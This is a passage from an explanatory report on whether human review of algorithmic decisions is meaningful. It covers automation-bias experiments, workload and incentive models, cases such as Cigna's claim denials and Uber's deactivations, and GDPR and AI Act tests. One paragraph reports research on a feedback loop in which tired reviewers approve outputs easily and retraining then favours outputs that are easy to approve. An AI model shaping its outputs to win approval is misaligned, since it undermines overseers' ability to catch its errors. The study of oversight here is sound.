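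Honeycutt and colleagues report that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their detailed results for this experiment are weaker. The people who redrew boxes did not differ significantly from the others in trust or in their estimates of accuracy, but they were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Across all participants, the average estimate of accuracy fell between the first round and the last. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any of these results.

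Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace those words with their own choices, although which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion. Giving this feedback did not significantly affect trust in the system or estimates of its accuracy. This time, all groups thought the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed at 80%.

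Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a plain mistake makes it more memorable, while adjusting a matter of opinion feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. That is plausible, but images and textbook passages differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, the opposite trends are a problem for review. Correction can help a person question one label and record a better one, though redrawing a box or choosing new words takes extra seconds. But it is a poor way to judge how good the model is. A caseworker who has corrected labels all month may be sure that the model is getting better, or worse, when nothing has changed, and she will then accept too many labels or too few. The error rate in a random sample of checked files would be a more reliable guide.

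## How workload, incentives and procedure turn review into ratification

A well-designed screen helps a caseworker only if she has the time and a reason to use it. Her employer decides how many files she gets, what her supervisor measures and how much work it takes to accept or reject a label. Under some of these conditions, even a careful caseworker ends up ratifying the classifier's labels. *How context matters* (2025), a study of welfare staff who oversee automated decisions, examines such conditions because earlier research had focused on people's cognitive limits.

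### Time

Suppose the town gives a caseworker 400 benefits applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If it takes four minutes to read a file and look for a lodger's contract, she can read 120 files and must accept the other 280 unread. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the pile contains eight errors, and she can expect to come across two or three of them if she picks files at random.

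*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports its 2026 findings on employers that use automated recruitment tools to score how well each candidate fits a job. Most employers regarded the tools as support for a human decision, since hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

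In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager can therefore assess some applications herself and merely ratify the tool's rating on others. Her habit is understandable, because she needs only a few good people and will never hear about a strong candidate whom the tool wrongly marked red.

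The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which is a matching rule rather than a trained model. It compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and either pays the claim or marks it as not medically necessary. A medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, then signs off on the denial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of these claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed.

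The speed was part of the business case. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and expected to save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims that it would previously have paid. That is about $135 per claim, less than a proper review would have cost.

Cigna defends PxDx as a simple sorting process that doesn't use artificial intelligence, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and speeds up payment. The review happens after treatment, and patients' doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, published by Becker's, reports that the company describes its own doctors' work as individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent at a time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that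 submitting 50 claims took ten seconds.

Patients have sued Cigna. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and maintains that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. No court has decided what the doctors reviewed. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and expected to argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a group.

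Comparing a code with a list takes little medical judgement, as Cigna says, but the code can omit facts that show whether care is necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals uncover few such errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

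Cigna also points out that the system pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. Those claims never needed a doctor's sign-off, so the figure does not measure how often doctors disagreed with a proposed denial. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives that rate.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Even a caseworker with enough time needs a reason to spend it on checking. She gains from a check only if

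*p* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the label is wrong, *R* is what catching the error is worth to her and *c* is what the check costs her. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes more than a glance. Catching a wrong label brings her some satisfaction and perhaps a word of praise, which together are worth an hour of her time. If 2% of labels are wrong, a check brings her 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes' worth of benefit on average. She loses 1.8 minutes on every file she checks.

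The calculation is different for the public. Suppose a wrong label costs an applicant €600, and three minutes of a caseworker's time cost the town €2. The table assumes a check always finds the error.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Value of a check to the caseworker (cost: 3 minutes) | Value of a check to the public (cost: €2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | €60 |
| 5% | 3 minutes | €30 |
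| 2% | 1.2 minutes | €12 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 minutes | €3 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 minutes | €1.20 |

When a classifier's error rate is between about 0.3% and 5%, the public would benefit from checks that the caseworker has no personal incentive to make. A town enters this range when it replaces a classifier that has a 10% error rate with one that has a 2% error rate.

Applicants may still be better off. With the old classifier, 40 of every 400 labels were wrong, and if caseworkers caught half of them, 20 errors remained. The new one leaves eight errors even if nobody checks its labels. But in that case the town is paying for a review that does nothing, and it may be telling applicants that the review protects them.

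Real caseworkers do not calculate like this for every file, and many check because they care about the applicants. The model predicts only the direction of the pressure. As it predicts, people in the maze experiments caught more wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. Spatola (2026) likewise argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and lack of time can make it rational for officials to rely on a system.

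An employer can put reviewers under pressure to ratify decisions without wanting any particular answer. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. ProPublica found that they received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Both may be true, because if signing denials in batches is the fastest way to clear cases, a doctor who wants a good speed score has a reason to do it even without a bonus for denials.

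The town could reward caseworkers for each override, but that would also give them a reason to override correct labels. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would also give caseworkers more reason to check. If 4% of the files carried a planted wrong label, the total error rate would rise from 2% to about 6%, and a check would be worth about three and a half minutes of a caseworker's time. That works only if she gets the same credit for catching planted errors as real ones and cannot tell them apart. The planted errors would also take up 16 of the 400 files she reviews each day.

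### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a migrant's case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The Home Office would not disclose the full list of recommendations, but its training materials mention the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations.

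Officials have to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. They also have less time to change their minds after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting it.

The requirement to explain has little effect on whether it pays to open a file, because most labels are right and need no explanation. It matters more once a caseworker has read the file and has doubts. Let *q* be the probability, in her view, that the label is wrong, *V* the value she places on getting the case right and *w* the cost of writing the reason. If she rejects the label, she can expect *qV* − *w*. If she accepts it, she can expect (1 − *q*)*V*. Rejecting is better for her only if

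*q* > 1/2 + *w*/(2*V*)

If she did not have to write a reason, she would reject any label she thought more likely wrong than right. If *V* is 60 minutes and writing the reason takes 12, she needs to be more than 60% sure that the label is wrong. If she also expects a 12-minute conversation with her supervisor, she needs to be more than 70% sure. She would then let a label stand even though she has read the file and thinks the label is 65% likely to be wrong.

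Written reasons make people think, help the organisation find faults in the model and could expose someone like the racist admissions officer who overrides the system to do harm. These are good arguments for requiring reasons for overrides, but they apply to acceptances too. At one minute each, reasons for 400 acceptances would take almost seven hours to write, and people would soon paste in stock phrases. The town could instead ask for reasons for 20 acceptances a day, chosen at random after the caseworker has made her decisions.

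The Home Office defends IPIC by saying it only helps staff find work. In a statement that the ICO reproduced in a decision on one of the information requests, the department said that business rules recommend which action officials might consider next, so that staff could spend more time on casework and less on searching for the next record. The unequal rules do limited harm if accepting a recommendation only opens a full assessment, but they matter a great deal if it leads more or less directly to a change in someone's bail conditions.

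Privacy International argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It infers this from the rules and gives no figure for how often officials reject them. The people affected can also do little to expose mistakes. In a later complaint reported by Computer Weekly, Privacy International objected that these people receive no meaningful information about how the Home Office uses their data.

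### Who takes the blame

From 2014, Polish job centres used a score based on 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the first profile was for the 2% to 5% who were likely to find work fairly quickly. About two thirds were in the second profile, which received the most help. The third, with around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes this group as formally excluded from most employment programmes.

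Clerks could refuse the computer's profile, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The government introduced profiling to tailor support to individuals and get better value for money. It intended the tool to be advisory, with staff making the final decision. But the Ministry of Labour also wanted more standardised decisions, and overrides make them less uniform. A clerk who overrides a profile also has to defend her own judgement, whereas she can blame the computer if she accepts a profile that turns out to be wrong.

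Accepting the label offers less protection after a serious failure, when investigators look for the person who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Ines, the caseworker who saw only a name, a label and a score, is in this position because her name is on a decision she could not check.

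Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. These cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. The term is less apt for a doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials a month, because she knows that she has not studied the patients' files, even if she did not design the process.

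The reviewing doctor's signature is useful to the insurer in any case. Van Terheyden at first suspected that the medical director who had signed his letter hadn't taken much care. Cigna argued in court that it met the terms of its health plans because its doctors were the ones who used the algorithm. The judge, Dale Drozd, was not persuaded. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he objected to a reading under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted by Courthouse News. The order let part of the lawsuit continue and did not decide whether the patients' account was true.

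### Losing the skill to disagree

A caseworker who always sees the model's label gets less practice at classifying files herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to intervene when they must. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Experienced people lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers may never acquire them.

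Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's research rather than an experiment of their own. That research includes work on software developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither task is much like reading benefits files. Brain activity during a task also doesn't show whether people could still do the task without help a year later.

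Most of the experiments on wrong labels are too short to show whether people lose their own ability or only defer to the AI. In the heart-sound and chess experiments, people deferred without losing ability. Spatola reports an effect that may lie between deference and lost ability. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and were then worse at noticing those systems' mistakes, even obvious ones.

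One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. This is a good answer for agents but a weaker one for a classifier that gives one label per file, because the caseworker has much less to keep track of. The evidence about agents may therefore overstate the difficulty of her review.

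Loss of skill could also affect the model. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired people approve outputs too easily, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve. In the town, caseworkers who no longer notice lodgers' contracts would accept the label "joint household", and a classifier retrained on those decisions would label lodgers as partners with higher confidence.

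The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward volume. If the caseworker classified one file in ten unaided, at four minutes each, those 40 files would take two hours and 40 minutes of her day, leaving 53 seconds instead of 72 for each of the remaining 360. Practice without the model therefore worsens the shortage of time unless the town also reduces her workload.

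### Why a low change rate is not proof

The Polish figure of 1% suggests weak human review, and VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of further violence by a partner or former partner, has a reputation for the same problem. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software assigns the case one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level helps determine how much protection the woman receives. In a 2022 external audit, the research group Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. Spain's Interior Ministry has defended VioGén as an aid to officers, who can order more protection than the software recommends.

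In the version that Eticas audited, officers could raise the level but not lower it. This makes sense if underestimating danger is the worse mistake. But officers who thought a level was too high had to leave it in place, so the 95% may include cases where they disagreed but could not record it. The remaining 5% includes only increases, so it cannot be compared directly with the 1% in Poland, where clerks could refuse any profile.

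A low override rate can also mean that the labels are good, but nobody has an independent count of how many Polish profiles were wrong. Such a count would be hard to make, because how far someone is from finding a job is partly a matter of interpretation.

Polish clerks could influence the result before the computer produced it. They asked each person about the main obstacle to returning to work and matched the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew how the options affected the score could steer someone towards the second profile without refusing the computer's decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some cases, decisions might be adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The statistics on refusals would not show this steering.

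Practice also differed between offices. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others its profile was one part of a broader assessment. If 90 offices of equal size never refused a profile and ten refused 10% of them, the average refusal rate would be 1%, which matches neither group.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline in how often reviewers disagree with a system because it may mean that they are giving in, though it may also mean that the system has improved. They also suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as often as before. This helps somewhat, although experienced reviewers get faster too. The 1% figure alone would not establish ratification in Poland, but the case is fairly strong because clerks also lacked time and feared their supervisors.

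A higher override rate can be just as misleading. For example, a hiring tool might mark 20 candidates green, 30 amber and 50 red, and recommend interviews only for the green ones. A manager might then read the green and amber applications carefully, reject eight green candidates and invite three amber ones. She would have changed 11% of the tool's recommendations, which looks like active review, but she would not have read any of the 50 red applications.

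## Legal tests for meaningful human involvement

Courts and regulators still have to decide whether the manager who never opened the 50 red applications took part in rejecting them. European data protection law and the EU's AI Act treat human review differently, and an organisation can comply with one while breaking the other. Under data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on human review, and people affected by automated decisions get extra protection. The AI Act requires certain systems to allow human oversight as a safety measure.

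### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone, such as cutting a social benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

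An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

Human review can come before a decision, where it keeps the decision outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a remedy. This gives organisations a reason to have a person click "accept" before a decision is made. If that person's review counts as meaningful, the organisation does not need an exception under Article 22, and the applicant cannot use the Article to contest the result, though other laws may allow an appeal.

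Under the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, from 2017 and 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this phrase. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They set no minimum time per case or minimum share of overrides.

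### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score. If the bank alone had made a decision, she would have struggled to find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA could refer her to the bank, and the bank did not know.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought credit agencies, as well as lenders, under Article 22. Even if a bank employee signs the refusal, the automated decision may have been made before the file reached her.

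Suppose a private company scored the town's benefits applicants for the likelihood that they live with a partner, and caseworkers cut the payment of nearly everyone with a high score. By the same reasoning, the company might be making automated decisions even though the town sent every decision letter. It is less clear how strongly the caseworkers must draw on the score. They might read the files of applicants who score 0.72 but simply follow the score at 0.95, and so draw strongly on it for only some applicants.

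### Uber's fraud team

Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud took the company to court in Amsterdam. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialised team then investigated and deactivated an account only if two of its members agreed. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

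The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the reviews had been little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the messages to three of the four drivers gave no details of what they had done wrong, and that Uber told all four the decision was final.

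In principle, two investigators who must agree are a stronger check than a single caseworker with a queue of 400 files. But the appeal ruling shows that describing the procedure is not enough to establish meaningful human involvement. If the reviewers had contacted the drivers, they could also have obtained information the software lacked, such as the reason for a detour.

In a later case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

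The fine, though large, gives little guidance on borderline reviews. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the original complaint, says the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. The authority therefore didn't have to decide how good a review must be.

Uber disputes part of that finding, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It counted 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

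### The British test

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most organisations may now automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. The test therefore mainly determines whether an organisation must provide safeguards, such as information and a way to contest the result, rather than whether it may automate the decision.

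The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of a reviewer. She should:

- assess the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

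The ICO's list largely matches what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It doesn't mention workload or a reviewer's motives, though the ICO says the list isn't exhaustive. Marek, whose manager marks him down for overriding the classifier, might satisfy every item.

The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. This is a problem for organisations that send only doubtful cases to people. If the town labels every application above 0.95 automatically, those decisions are solely automated, however carefully caseworkers read the rest. Checking a random sample can reveal errors among the confident cases, but it doesn't change the legal status of the applications outside the sample. The ICO used the same reasoning in its findings on recruitment, where managers barely looked at the candidates marked red.

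The ICO's approach may leave a gap for simple rules. When software only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO does not count the result as the system's decision. A British insurer with a matching rule like Cigna's PxDx might argue that its software only applies a preset rule. That argument would be harder to make under the Dutch authority's document, which covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning.

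The ICO's guidance still appears to be a draft. The regulator published it on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect before 2027.

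### What other regulators look for

The Dutch authority's consultation document gives organisations questions to ask about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the governance. It is not a checklist, and the authority planned to revise it after the consultation.

Many of the questions concern what the reviewer can add. Software might flag a warehouse worker as underperforming because she clocked in late, while her manager knows she was at the dentist. A reviewer who is allowed to consider only the data the software used can add little, and the authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated. By this standard, a caseworker who can ask an applicant about unexplained transfers can add much more than one who can only reread the file.

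Formal authority is also not enough. In another of the document's examples, a manager receives a warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. According to the document, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool for the Polish job centres warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

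The authority does not set an ideal reviewing time because it depends on the decision. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an output, as a starting point for further investigation, and inserting deliberate errors. But it cautions that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to disagree.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, goes further in one respect. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) proposes that organisations should presume a system is acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. This is advice, not a legal interpretation, and it would be hard to apply in court because reviewers' reasons for accepting a label are rarely recorded.

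The same report describes how the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it could not have protected students even if its members had understood every flaw.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and those that employers use to select candidates. Article 14 mainly addresses the companies that supply these systems, while Article 26 covers the organisations that use them.

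Paragraph 1 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The supplier either builds these measures into the system or specifies what the user must do.

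Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
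- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Point (b) is unusual for a law about products because it names a psychological tendency. But it requires only awareness of that tendency, so a training slide may satisfy the wording and change very little. Akter and colleagues' warning about bias barely changed how often analysts agreed with a model.

Under point (d), a caseworker can do more than replace one label with another. She can disregard the output "joint household" and assess the file as if the model had never labelled it. But the article doesn't give her the power to revise the scheme, so she still couldn't record a temporary carer.

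Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate verification matters because two officers who both trust the same match provide little more protection than one. As with Uber's two investigators, the number of people who sign off proves little about whether their involvement was meaningful.

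Suppliers can only make oversight possible. Article 26 therefore requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which those people must catch errors.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and recruitment, so the original date is unreliable.

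### A reviewer who approves 98% of labels

Suppose a caseworker reviewed 1,000 applications and changed 20 of the classifier's labels. Her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she was just accepting the labels without assessing them. A lawyer would need other facts to tell whether her review counted as meaningful involvement, and those facts differ between the legal tests.

| Test | Facts to establish |
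|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the guidelines | Whether she had the authority and competence to change labels, and whether she considered all the relevant data |
| SCHUFA ruling | Whether another organisation produced the score, and how often the payment would have been different without it |
| UK Article 22A and the ICO's draft | Whether she assessed each application before the decision took effect, and what records show it |
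| Dutch consultation document | What she knew that the model did not, how much time she had, and what happened to her after an override |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | What the supplier disclosed about the model's limits, what training and support the town gave her, and whether she could disregard the label or stop the system |

Suppose the software's log shows that she opened 150 files, made all 20 of her changes in those files, and accepted the other 850 labels from a list. Under the ICO's draft, she was meaningfully involved in at most 150 decisions. The town owes the other 850 applicants the safeguards for automated decisions, including those who received the higher payment, because granting a benefit also has a legal effect. In the EU, the town would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely a law that authorises the automation.

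The log is less conclusive under the AI Act. The supplier may have met Article 14 in full, since the system let her open every file and override every label. The town may still have breached Article 26 if it gave her so many files that she could not use these powers.

To apply the SCHUFA test, the town could have other caseworkers label a sample of the same applications without seeing the model's labels. If they agreed with the model 97% of the time, its label probably made little difference to most payments. If they agreed only 80% of the time, the original caseworker's 98% agreement would suggest that she drew strongly on the model's label, although the other caseworkers' labels aren't always right.

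The caseworker's approval rate could still attract attention, because some guidance treats routine agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. She could easily look more independent by overriding more labels at random. If the 20 labels she changed were the only wrong ones, overriding another 30 would bring her approval rate down to 95% but introduce 30 new mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

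All these tests assume that a reviewer with enough authority, information and training can protect people from a faulty system. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

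His first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations and training have not solved the problem.

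The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame from the people who chose it to those who operate it. This objection would hold even if reviewers got better at their work. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to buy the system. Green points out that the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%.

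Green finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult the score, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, in which case it has to be good enough for that purpose.

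Green's alternative has two stages, and in the first the agency must justify the system in writing. Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the system is. For other uses, the right arrangement depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
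|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If an agency plans to have people oversee the system, it must also show that they can do so. Developers would run experiments with laypeople, then with the officials who will use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

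For the town, the table suggests splitting the benefits decision. Software could check whether a second adult is registered at the address, since that takes no discretion. A caseworker would decide whether two people who share some meals and bills form one household, because that does take discretion. She would use the classifier's help only if a trial had shown that she decides better with it.

### How strong is the objection?

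In Green's evidence, how well people oversee algorithms seems to depend on the task and on what the reviewer can find out. He acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, they had information that the tool lacked. This variation supports his demand for a test of each arrangement.

Some of his evidence also depends on what counts as a better decision. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may be prejudiced, or may be considering something the score leaves out. If judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, that is a strong reason to suspect prejudice. A higher detention rate alone is weaker evidence, because the algorithm predicts risk but doesn't determine how much risk justifies detention.

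The laboratory trials in his proposal last hours or days, so they won't show how reviewers perform after a year of 400 files a day. The later monitoring would have to measure that. An elected council may also approve a bad system because it saves money. The proposal covers government agencies, so it would not have protected Uber's drivers.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but wants to repair oversight through institutional design. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, he assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies already guard against these problems in officials through limited terms, shared decisions, duties to give reasons and review by courts. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

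He also distinguishes oversight in which there is no decision until a person makes it from oversight in which a person corrects a decision that the system has already made or supported. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. If the caseworker's own judgement is supposed to be the decision, the town could make her record it before she sees the label. If her job is to correct errors, a second reviewer or an outside audit may help more. These ideas are reasonable, but they need the same evidence that Green demands of any other form of oversight, because three caseworkers on a panel who all see "joint household" first may make the same mistake.

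### Review as a matter of respect

Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when the Dutch authority fined Uber, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". She did not make this depend on how many deactivations were wrong. On this view, someone who is about to lose her income is entitled to have a person consider her circumstances, even if a machine would be right just as often.

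Green himself accepts that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement call for a human. But this does not justify having a human merely ratify a machine's decision. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds shows the patient no more respect than software would, and the signature may mislead the patient about how the decision was made.

The argument also fits badly with the EDPS's definition, under which oversight is meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. A caseworker might listen to an applicant, take her account seriously and reach the same result as the model. The applicant would have gained something that a count of errors does not measure.

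To contest a decision, people need information about how it was made as well as someone to listen. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim before a court or the competent authority, and can't use the claim alone as grounds to refuse. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise rejected Uber's attempt to withhold information about its fraud detection. An applicant who learns that monthly transfers led to the label "joint household" can send in her lodger's contract to show that the transfers were rent, which she wouldn't know to do if she were told only that her score was 0.72.

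Green objects to review after the event because people must first suffer the decision, then know they can challenge it and have the means to do so. The town could reduce this problem by writing to applicants before it cuts their payment. If it planned to label 4,000 applications "joint household" in a month, a 15-minute conversation with each applicant would take 1,000 hours. If the town offered the conversation in the letter and one in ten accepted, the conversations would take 100 hours, but the people who didn't reply might include those who were ill, couldn't read the letter or were afraid of the benefits office.

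## Measuring whether review improves decisions

A town can pass every legal test for human oversight and still make more mistakes with caseworkers reviewing the classifier's decisions than without them, because the tests mostly concern what a reviewer knows and what she may do. To find out whether her changes improve decisions, the town has to count errors with and without her review. The override rate is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't measure whether her changes reduce errors.

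### Two reviewers with the same override rate

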